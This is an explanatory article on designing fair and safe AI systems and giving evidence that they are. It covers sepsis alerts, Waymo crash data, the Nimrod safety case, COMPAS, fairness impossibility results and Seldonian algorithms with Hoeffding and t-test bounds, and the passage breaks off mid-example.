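# Designing fair and safe AI systems and showing that failures are unlikely

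## What developers have to prevent and what they have to show

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help banks choose whom to lend to, warn hospitals about patients in danger and drive taxis. Most of them learn from examples that a developer collects. A training procedure adjusts the many numbers in a mathematical function, called a model, until its outputs fit the examples well. The developer doesn't specify the model's behaviour rule by rule, and a model that is right on average can still injure some people or serve one group much worse than another.

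Developers have to make undesirable behaviour rare and give other people good reason to believe that it is rare. Undesirable behaviour means anything a system does that its developers or the people affected have ruled out, whether dangerous or unfair. The two jobs overlap, since a careful test both finds faults and produces evidence, but a developer can do one well and fail at the other.

### A hospital alert

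Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. Patients who get fluids and antibiotics promptly die less often, so hospitals want to detect sepsis early, and many have bought software to help. One widely used model comes from Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) describe its second version in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Every 15 minutes, the model uses data in each patient's medical record to compute a score from 0 to 100. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment.

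A hypothetical hospital uses an alert that warns staff when a patient seems to be developing sepsis. The hospital serves a larger group of patients, A, and a smaller group, B, which might differ in age, ethnicity or something else. The alert can miss patients who are developing sepsis, and its miss rate is the share of real cases it fails to detect. It can also go off for patients who do not have sepsis, and staff who see too many false alarms may stop responding to true ones.

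Group B could easily get worse service without anyone intending it. The developers have fewer B patients to learn from, and the instruments may be less accurate for them. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, miss low oxygen in some racial groups, and that error can carry through into sepsis predictions, according to *Transforming sepsis management*. Staff may also order fewer blood tests for some patients than for others. Developers commonly fill these gaps by assuming the missing results would have been normal, which probably introduces bias, according to *Potential source of bias in AI models*.

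This example can illustrate the basic terms. Harm is what people suffer, such as a death after late treatment or side effects from antibiotics that a patient did not need. A hazard is a condition of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a broken data feed from the laboratory. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes from an international standard. A requirement is a written, testable limit on undesirable behaviour, such as a maximum miss rate for each group, with a rule for counting misses. "The alert should be reliable" does not qualify because it sets no testable limit. A safeguard is a part of the system that prevents or limits harm, such as a fallback that pages a nurse whenever the laboratory feed breaks. The stakeholders are the patients, the staff, the hospital's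 managers, the public and the regulator, who all have an interest in how the alert behaves.

Assurance is the work of giving those stakeholders justified confidence that the system meets its requirements. The term comes from accountancy, and in the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* it covers measuring and evaluating a system and communicating the results. Developers or others can do this work, as the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* makes clear. A glossary from NIST, the US standards institute, includes the phrase "grounds for justified confidence". "Justified" is the most important word in that phrase, because promotional material can also raise confidence.

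### Good behaviour without proof, and proof without good behaviour

The driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, have a clean record in Atlanta, but it is still too short to show that they have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in their first 5.4 million driverless miles there. Typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. If serious crashes happen independently and at the human rate, the chance of seeing none is e^−1.2, or about 30%. Waymo would need roughly 13.5 million miles without such a crash before that chance fell to 5%.

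None of this suggests that the cars are dangerous in Atlanta, where they had 94% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, too large a difference to be explained by chance. Across five areas and more than 220 million miles, Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 47 crashes, which implies about 50 expected and 3 observed. The case for Atlanta therefore rests on less severe crashes and on other cities, and someone has to argue that these are a fair guide to serious crashes on Atlanta's roads.

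Quartz (2026) reported that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners. In one independent evaluation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, used its own standard to select the crashes that a driver would normally have reported to the police. It found 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

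The opposite failure killed 14 people on 2 September 2006, when a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. The manufacturers had already written a safety case for the Nimrod, a structured argument with evidence that the aircraft was acceptably safe. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the work took four years, that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in it, and that officials signed it off during a slide presentation. The safety case, which he described as "paper safety", left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

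The inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People took that record as proof of safety and wrote the document to match.

### Meeting the requirements, and having the right ones

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether a system that meets those requirements does what its users and society need. For the invented sepsis alert, verification might consist of counting the misses in each group and comparing them with the limits. Validation would include asking the nurses whether a warning ten minutes before sepsis sets in is useful to them.

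Hundreds of US hospitals installed the first version of Epic's sepsis alert model after its release in 2018, and it then did poorly in several outside tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in two county emergency departments it "fails to achieve meaningful sensitivity" (the share of real cases that a system catches). One of the possible reasons listed in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the order can look accurate in a test while giving the doctor little new information.

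Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. To check for this, they reran the analysis, ending it at the first sign that a clinician had suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test). The model's ability to tell patients with sepsis from the rest dropped only slightly. This validation result is fairly reassuring, although the model still raised many false alarms.

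The number of false alarms depends partly on what is counted. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the second version on 31,951 hospital stays at another health system. When they counted each stay once, by its highest score, they found about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they counted each prediction separately, which is closer to what staff experience, they found 24. A hospital that set its false-alarm limit by stay could therefore approve an alert that its staff would find unbearable.

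There is little evidence on whether AI sepsis prediction helps patients survive. According to the systematic review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, most studies measure how well a model sorts past patients, and few look at its effects on clinical work or on patients.

### Two traditions

Safety engineering developed in industries where failures can kill, such as aviation, nuclear power and the railways. Its practitioners start by listing hazards. They remove those they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the others, and record the residual risk for somebody to accept or refuse. Under British regulation, the owner of a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and other industries followed.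 Feakins and colleagues stress that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. Safety engineering also has a long record of its own failures. Haddon-Cave found that the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash had foreshadowed the Nimrod's faults. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.

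Research on algorithmic discrimination is younger and has mostly taken shape since the mid-2010s. According to Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, developers for decades judged a model by a single accuracy figure and considered it neutral. Researchers then recognised that a model can be accurate on average and still discriminate. A credit model may raise a bank's profits while refusing creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data come from decades when lenders avoided their neighbourhoods. Researchers first responded by requiring some statistic, such as the rate of favourable decisions or the rate of errors, to be equal across groups. Ferrara objects that auditors often compute the gap between groups as one number and compare it with a fixed threshold, as if the number were exact. In small groups, much of the gap may be noise,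 so Ferrara wants statistical tests that account for group size. Safety engineers face much the same problem when they have only a few crashes to count.

### One form for both

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, wrote fairness and safety limits in the same way. Whoever sets the limit chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, the most of it that is acceptable, and the confidence required. In symbols:

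Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns. The function g gives the amount of undesirable behaviour minus the limit, so the model is within the limit when g is zero or less. δ (delta) is the accepted probability that, because of chance variation in the data, training returns a model that breaks the limit. It is not the share of patients who come to harm. If δ is 0.05 and the developers could collect fresh data and train again many times, at most one run in twenty would return a model that breaks the limit.

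For a safety limit on the invented alert, g is the miss rate minus the highest acceptable miss rate. For a fairness limit, g is the size of the gap between the miss rates of groups A and B, minus the largest acceptable gap. The same statistical methods can then handle either limit.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on one problem of each kind, using algorithms they call Seldonian. The fairness problem was to predict the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence. The safety problem was to adjust insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed doses that led to more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, even though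 its objective penalised them. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such doses in 200 trials. However, such a method controls only what someone has written into g. Thomas and colleagues say it does not address harms the user never considered, so separate validation is still needed.

Safety techniques can be applied to fairness at later stages too. A shield is a component that checks a running system's decisions and overrides those that would break a rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) builds shields that keep simulated cars from hitting other road users. It then builds fairness shields, which keep differences in how groups are treated within a set limit by changing as few decisions as possible, or the least costly ones.

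Fairness is still more contested than safety, as real sepsis data show. In the evaluation by Tuttle and colleagues, Epic's model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in patients under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, still well below 67%. But the model also raised a false alarm in about 32% of the older patients' stays without sepsis, compared with less than 1% of the younger patients'. A single threshold produced both results. Whether it is unfair, and to whom, depends on whether one thinks miss rates or false alarm rates should be equal across age groups, which more data will not settle.

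Safety limits usually cap a rate of harm, such as the share of sepsis cases an alert misses. Setting them also takes judgement, since regulators, users and developers have to agree how much residual risk to tolerate, but a lower rate is better. A smaller gap between groups is not necessarily better. An alert that misses 40% of cases in both groups has no gap, while one that misses 10% in group A and 20% in group B has a ten-point gap but is better for both groups. A hospital that sets only a fairness limit could end up with the worse alert, so it also needs a cap on the miss rate.

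Comparing groups also requires enough cases from each. If group A makes up the large majority of patients, the developers of the hypothetical alert could estimate its overall miss rate quite precisely from that group alone. To estimate the gap between the groups, they also need enough sepsis cases in group B, and they may have to wait or go to other hospitals to find them.

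## Stating what counts as undesirable behaviour

Staff at the invented hospital might worry that the sepsis alert will miss patients, and miss more of them in group B. Nobody can test that worry until someone decides which patients count as missed, how many misses are too many, and how sure the developers must be that the alert stays below that number. Before that, the developers need to list the ways the alert could do harm, because the staff may be worrying about the wrong one.

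### Listing the hazards

Engineers commonly use failure mode and effects analysis to work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The method suits machinery, but a sepsis alert can do harm even when every part works as designed, for example by going off so often that nurses stop looking at it.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers such cases because it treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst starts from unacceptable losses and identifies the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who controls what, and with what information, and examines how each control action could do harm and why that harm might happen.

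For the alert, the losses are death or injury after late treatment, harm from needless antibiotics, and either harm falling more heavily on one group. One hazard is that a patient is developing sepsis and no clinician knows. The diagram is a loop in which monitors and the laboratory send readings to the patient's record, the software computes a score and alerts a nurse, the nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor, and the doctor orders treatment, which changes the next readings. In STPA, an action can be unsafe in four ways: it doesn't happen, it happens when it shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. This table applies them to the alert itself.

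| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No alert for a patient developing sepsis | An oximeter overstates the patient's blood oxygen | A limit on the miss rate |
| An alert for a patient without sepsis | Recent surgery has raised the patient's heart rate | A limit on false alarms per nurse per shift |
| An alert that comes too late | The laboratory takes hours to return a result | A minimum warning time |
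| An alert that stops too soon | One normal reading clears it | The alert stays on until a nurse has examined the patient |

The first three rows lead to limits that the developers can check by counting cases, and the last leads to a design rule that they can check by inspecting the software. The analyst would do the same for the nurse's call and the doctor's order, where the causes might be a short-staffed night shift or a doctor who has learned to distrust the alert. Night nurses should take part because they know about such problems and software developers usually don't. The Nimrod's crews did not help with the aircraft's safety case in this way.

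### Who is affected

A medical AI system can be unfair to people other than patients. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes at least eight kinds of stakeholder, including expert users, accident investigators and insurers. It criticises work on fairness for usually considering only the people who receive a prediction and neglecting others, such as clinicians. Epic's model raised far more false alarms for older patients than for younger ones, so nurses on a geriatric ward could have to do most of the extra work.

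The developers also have to decide how to divide the patients into groups. Software that classifies skin lesions is usually less accurate on darker skin, and researchers tend to measure this gap using a few broad skin types. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, treat skin tone as a continuous scale. They argue that broad types can hide poor results for people whose tone is unusual within their type. Group B could likewise contain a smaller group for whom the alert works poorly.

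Finer divisions leave fewer cases in each group. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest gap detectable with a group of a given size. Nobody could enforce a limit smaller than that.

### Four measures of fairness

Developers sometimes hope to avoid the question by removing group membership from the model's inputs. According to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), this rarely works because other inputs often reveal the group. Someone still has to compare the results for each group, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do it, four of which come up most often.

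**Demographic parity** requires the same share of positive decisions in each group. The alert would have to go off for the same percentage of A and B patients. This can make sense in hiring or university admissions, where the institution may want equal acceptance rates or the law may require them. Demographic parity also doesn't depend on records of who really qualified, so bias in those records can't distort it. But Hardt and his co-authors point out that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another. And if 8% of A patients and 5% of B patients develop sepsis, even an alert that is never wrong violates demographic parity.

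**Equal opportunity** requires that, among people who really have the outcome in question, such as borrowers who would repay or patients who are developing sepsis, the same share in each group gets the positive decision. For the alert, this means equal miss rates, which relate to the most serious harm in this example. A perfect predictor always meets this requirement. Equal opportunity doesn't limit differences in false alarms between groups.

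**Equalised odds** adds that limit by requiring the groups to have equal false positive rates (the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags) as well as equal miss rates. Hardt and colleagues argue that this penalises models that work well only for the majority. A lender that predicts badly for a minority bears the cost itself, so it has a reason to collect better data. It could also comply in a less welcome way, by making its predictions worse for the better-served group.

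**Calibration** requires that, among people with the same score, the same fraction of each group turns out to have the outcome. A doctor can then read a score of 70 the same way for every patient. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration has long been an accepted standard in educational and psychological testing. Its counterpart for yes-or-no decisions is predictive parity, which requires each group to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct.

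All these measures use only group membership, predictions and outcomes, so they can miss unfairness in how a model reaches its decisions. Ferrara gives the example of a model in which one feature counts in a group's favour and another against it. The two effects may cancel out, so that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates even though the model treats individuals differently because of their group.

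### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that a single equation links a group's false positive rate (FPR), its miss rate or false negative rate (FNR), its PPV and its base rate p, which is the share of the group that really has the outcome:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The equation follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, 500 have the condition. With a miss rate of 30%, the system flags 350 of them. If the PPV is 60%, these 350 make up 60% of all flags, so about 233 flags are false. The false flags are all among the 500 people without the condition, which gives a false positive rate of about 47%.

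In another group of 1,000 people, the base rate is 30%, but a flag is just as reliable and the system misses the same share of cases. The system flags 210 of the 300 real cases and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700 people, a false-flag rate of 20%. A healthy person in this group is therefore over twice as likely to get a false flag as one in the group with fewer cases, even though the system performs equally well for both groups on the other two measures.

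Better engineering can reduce the error rates, but it can't make all three quantities equal unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that setting a different threshold for each group can equalise the error rates. If the developers did this, the PPV would differ between the groups, and two patients with the same score could get different treatment.

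Researchers on educational and employment tests ran into this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026). Smola and Smola consider demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration in versions that apply to the whole range of scores. They prove that when base rates differ between groups, no useful score satisfies any two of these unless it predicts perfectly. They also prove that passing a finite list of fairness tests never certifies a model as fair, because when the groups' data differ, the model will always fail some further test. A hospital can't test for every difference, so it has to say which ones matter to it.

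In practice the conflict is often milder than the theorems suggest, since few people insist on exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models can keep the gaps in miss rate, false positive rate and PPV small at the same time, even when base rates differ moderately, and supported this with experiments on five real datasets. For example, suppose the first group has a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 65% and a miss rate of 35%, and the second has a base rate of 30%, a PPV of 55% and a miss rate of 25%. The equation then gives false positive rates of 35% and 26%. By accepting ten-point gaps in PPV and miss rate, the developers have cut the gap in false positive rates from 27 points to 9. Such a model is consistent with the equation, but the developers would still have to find one.

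Base rates can also change when people respond to a decision rule, for instance by complying with a law because they expect to be caught. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes conditions under which a rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal PPV. This result is of little help with sepsis, because patients don't choose whether to develop it.

### The dispute over COMPAS

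The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any score above 4 as higher risk. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

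Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own counts support this: 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with that label reoffended. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated. They also thought a threshold of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova found that the two groups' error rates still differed widely at a threshold of 7.

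Both sides' numbers were broadly right. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so by the equation COMPAS could not have been equally reliable for both groups and also had equal error rates. If it had had the same PPV and miss rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

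This explanation does not make the gap harmless. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. If the two sentences differ by a year, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not. Even if the score is well calibrated, anyone who thinks a person's punishment should not depend on whether other people reoffend has reason to object.

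*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the PPV but has little effect on the false positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Courts did not settle which measure was right. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep considering COMPAS scores. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), the court cautioned them that the tool's accuracy had not been fully validated and that it assesses the risk of groups, not individuals. The court also accepted gender as an input, because men and women have reoffended at different rates.

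Both sides treated a new arrest as a new offence. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol, so part of the difference in base rates may come from policing. No fairness measure computed from arrest records can separate the effect of policing from real differences in offending.

### Predicting the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much a poor proxy can distort decisions in US health care. It examined a widely used commercial algorithm that selects patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. At the hospital studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th led to a referral to the patient's own doctor.

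This team had the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Outside researchers rarely see more than an algorithm's outputs. The team compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

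The developers trained the algorithm to predict health care costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients. Even accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated Black patients' need for care, and a fairness test that compared the scores with later costs could have found no bias. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would be 46.5% without the disparity.

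The manufacturer then confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, and worked with the researchers on a replacement for the cost target. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the original model had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients. Changing the model to predict a combination of cost and health reduced the bias by 84%, according to HealthExec (Chicago Booth gives 86%). These figures describe the model's scores and do not establish how many more Black patients got a place in a programme.

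The developers of the sepsis alert could make the same mistake by counting only the cases that doctors diagnosed at the time. If staff order fewer blood tests for group B, some of its cases go undiagnosed, and the measured miss rate doesn't include the alert's failures to detect them. No limit on the miss rate would reveal this problem. The hospital could instead have doctors review a random sample of stays from both groups, including stays without a sepsis diagnosis, and apply one clinical definition to all of them. Some cases may still be uncertain because a blood test is missing.

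### How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Once the hospital has a sound way to count misses, it needs to set a limit on them. It could do this by comparing the system with people. If nurses and doctors working without the alert recognise 70% of sepsis cases in time, an alert that helps them recognise 85% is an improvement. This comparison is easy to explain, but its result depends on which staff are chosen and how well they were doing. If the staff already miss more cases in group B, an alert that only matches their performance preserves that gap.

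Regulators can also set an absolute limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for a member of the public. It regards about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It is easy to test whether a system meets such a limit, but someone has to justify the number chosen.

Between those extremes, the owner of a risk must still make it as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose the alert misses 15% of cases and a cheap change to the laboratory's schedule would reduce this to 10%. The hospital should make the change even if its absolute limit is 15%. The rule guards against complacency, but it is hard to put into a formula because it depends on what the next improvement would cost. The hospital can combine the approaches by setting a fixed limit and asking at each review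 whether it could reasonably do better.

Setting fairness limits requires the same judgement. Bell and colleagues suggest that a gap of 2%, 5% or even 10% in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on the use. The limit can apply to either a difference or a ratio. The "80% rule" in US employment practice, for example, uses the ratio of the rates at which two groups are selected. The choice matters when errors are rare, because a small difference can be a large ratio. Miss rates of 1% and 3% differ by only two percentage points, but patients in the second group are three times as likely to be missed. The invented hospital uses the difference because it shows how many more patients per hundred cases the alert would miss in group B.

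Developers know what is technically feasible, but they benefit from loose limits, so they shouldn't set them alone. Statisticians can't settle the limits either. In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive, and those ratios would justify very different thresholds. Bell's team want developers to talk with the people affected before choosing a measure. For the alert, that means patients from both groups, the nurses who would answer it and the managers who would pay for more staff. A regulator may impose stricter limits. Whoever decides should also write down why. Kaas and colleagues complain that the public has no access to the reasoning behind COMPAS's fairness measures.

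The last choice is how much confidence to require. A smaller δ makes it less likely that an unacceptable alert will pass its test by luck, but it needs more data. With 100 sepsis cases in group B and a true miss rate of 15%, chance could move the measured rate by seven points in either direction. Nobody could then show that the alert met a one-point limit on the gap between the groups.

### The alert's two requirements

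The invented hospital decides that a missed case is the most serious harm, so it uses miss rates to measure both safety and fairness. The alert misses a case if it has not gone off by the time the patient meets the clinical definition of sepsis, and each case counts once. An alert that went off for every patient would miss no cases, so the developers must also keep false alarms as low as they can within the limits. The hospital accepts that false positive rates and PPV may differ between the groups, and will monitor both.

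Its two requirements are:

1. The alert misses at most 15% of sepsis cases, with δ = 0.05.
2. Group B's miss rate exceeds group A's by at most 5 percentage points, with δ = 0.05.

The second limit only restricts how much worse the service can be for group B than for group A, because that is what the hospital is worried about. Each requirement has a 5% chance of failing through bad luck in the data, so the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 10%. The limits also allow a difference that patients in group B may not like. If group A has 80% of the sepsis cases, the alert could miss 14% of cases in A and 19% in B and still meet both limits.

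## Training a model that must pass a fairness and safety test

The developers of the hypothetical sepsis alert now have to train a model that meets both of the hospital's requirements. Training for accuracy alone does nothing to keep the gap between the groups small, so even the most accurate model may fail the test. If the developers train and test a new model after each failure, and try enough bad models, one will eventually pass by luck.

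*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed making the test part of the training algorithm. The algorithm returns a model only if data not used in training show, with the required confidence, that the model is within every limit. The paper gave a full account of a framework that the team, mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had outlined two years earlier. They called such algorithms Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who makes probabilistic predictions.

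### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

An ordinary training algorithm searches a set of possible models for the one that maximises an objective function f, such as accuracy. In symbols, where θ (theta) stands for a model:

maximise f(θ)

This formula does not limit the gap between groups. Thomas and colleagues use an artificial hiring example to show that an algorithm that never sees group membership may still treat the groups differently, even with unlimited and unbiased data.

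In the example, a company predicts applicants' aptitude from a résumé score, which is their true aptitude plus random noise. Half the applicants belong to a group whose aptitude averages +1, and half to a group whose aptitude averages −1. Because of the noise, an extreme score is partly luck, so the most accurate prediction is two-thirds of the score. The first group's average score is 1 and its average prediction is 0.67, which is a third of a point too low. The second group's average prediction is −0.67, a third of a point too high, so the groups' average errors differ by 0.67 points. More data can't remove this gap, because the most accurate model has it.

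The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for the gap:

maximise f(θ) − λ × (size of the gap)

The number λ (lambda) determines how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, and it is hard to choose. In the hiring example, λ had to be about 4.9 to bring the average gap down to 0.1. Thomas and colleagues could find that value because they could simulate as many applicants as they liked, but a company has only its own records. A λ of 4.9 also means nothing to a manager or a nurse, who would understand a limit of 0.1 aptitude points or 5 percentage points.

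A bigger problem, which remains even when λ is well chosen, is that the penalty applies only to the gap in the training data. A model can have no gap among the patients it was trained on and a large one among future patients, which is more likely when the dataset is small. Penalised training still returns a model when there is too little data to judge it, and gives no warning of this.

Developers could instead forbid the algorithm from choosing any model that breaks the limit, but they would first have to know which models break it, and that is what they are trying to find out.

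### A limit on the algorithm

The framework puts the limit on the training algorithm. Any particular model either breaks the limit or doesn't, so it makes no sense to say that it has a 95% probability of being acceptable. An algorithm would return different models from different data, so one can ask how often it would return an unacceptable one. The designer's problem is to find an algorithm a that does the following:

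maximise f(a), subject to Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every limit i

With the same symbols as before, a model is within a limit when its g is zero or less. Finding the best possible algorithm is usually intractable, so an algorithm counts as Seldonian if it satisfies every limit and is designed to do well on f, even if it isn't the best possible.

The probability can't be 100%, because any finite set of patients might be unrepresentative. An algorithm that required certainty could therefore never return a model. Thomas and colleagues conceded in 2017 that nobody can guarantee in general that a learning algorithm will never produce undesirable behaviour.

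Normally the person applying an algorithm, such as a doctor or hiring manager, has to find settings that prevent harm. In this framework, the researcher who designs the algorithm must make it work with many possible limits and give users a simple way to enter their own. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the team's plain-language account, gives the example of a user who types |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1 to keep the false negative rates for men and women within ten percentage points of each other. In another design, users only label past records in which something went wrong, such as days when a patient's blood sugar fell too low, and don't need to know which settings caused the problem.

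### Split, select, test

There is no single Seldonian algorithm. The simplest design, which UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* teaches step by step, works like this:

1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. Use the candidate data to train one model, the candidate.
3. Use the safety data to compute an upper confidence bound on g for each limit. This is the safety test.
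4. Return the candidate if every bound is zero or less. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test, so the second step can use any training method, however crude, as long as the method never uses the safety data. Training on that data could produce a model that happens to do well on those patients, and the test would then overstate how well the model does on others.

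In its second step, the algorithm looks for the most accurate model that it also predicts will pass the test. If it considered accuracy alone, its candidate would often fail, and the algorithm would be useless. It predicts whether a model will pass by applying the test's formula to the candidate data, using the number of cases in the safety data. These predictions tend to be too optimistic because the model has been fitted to the same data. To compensate, the designers use what they call "a hack" and double the margin of error at this step.

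Thomas and colleagues also had to decide how to divide the data, because the model can't learn from any case used in the test. In the hiring example, they used 20% of the data to choose the candidate model and kept 80% for the test. They left the best division as an open question.

### Two ways to compute the bound

For a miss rate, each sepsis case counts as 1 if the alert missed it and 0 if not, and the average is the observed miss rate. The safety test has to work out how far the true rate might lie above this average. Hoeffding's inequality gives one answer. With probability at least 1 − δ,

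true rate ≤ observed rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of cases and ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality requires that the cases are independent and that each value lies within a known range, here 0 to 1. It assumes nothing else about how the values are distributed, so the margin has to be wide enough for the worst case. With δ at 0.05, the margin is 12.2 percentage points for 100 cases and 6.1 points for 400. Halving it takes four times as much data.

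Student's t-test gives a narrower margin by using the spread of the observed values:

true rate ≤ observed rate + t × s/√m

Here s is the sample standard deviation, and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.65 for large samples when δ is 0.05. If the alert misses 10 of 100 cases, the margin is 5 points instead of 12.2.

The t-test assumes that averages from repeated samples would follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The central limit theorem makes this nearly true for large samples, but the assumption can be badly wrong for small ones. Suppose the safety data contain only ten cases from group B and the alert catches them all. Because the observed values have no spread, the t-test gives an upper bound of 0% on the miss rate. Yet an alert that misses one case in five would catch ten in a row about 11% of the time, and the t-test would then give it the same 0% bound. Hoeffding's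 inequality gives an upper bound of 39% for the same ten cases.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on assumptions that are reasonable but not strictly true, as the t-test does, so its failure probability is only approximately limited to δ. They argue that such algorithms are acceptable because scientists, including medical researchers, routinely accept the same approximation, and because the strict version can need an impractical amount of data. In the hiring example, with a limit of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and it still broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials.

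### The alert takes its test

The developers of the hypothetical alert have set aside 1,000 sepsis cases, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The candidate model misses 80 of the A cases (10%) and 24 of the B cases (12%).

Overall, the alert misses 104 of 1,000 cases, or 10.4%. Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 cases is 3.9 percentage points, so the upper bound is 14.3%. This is below the limit of 15%, so the alert passes its first requirement.

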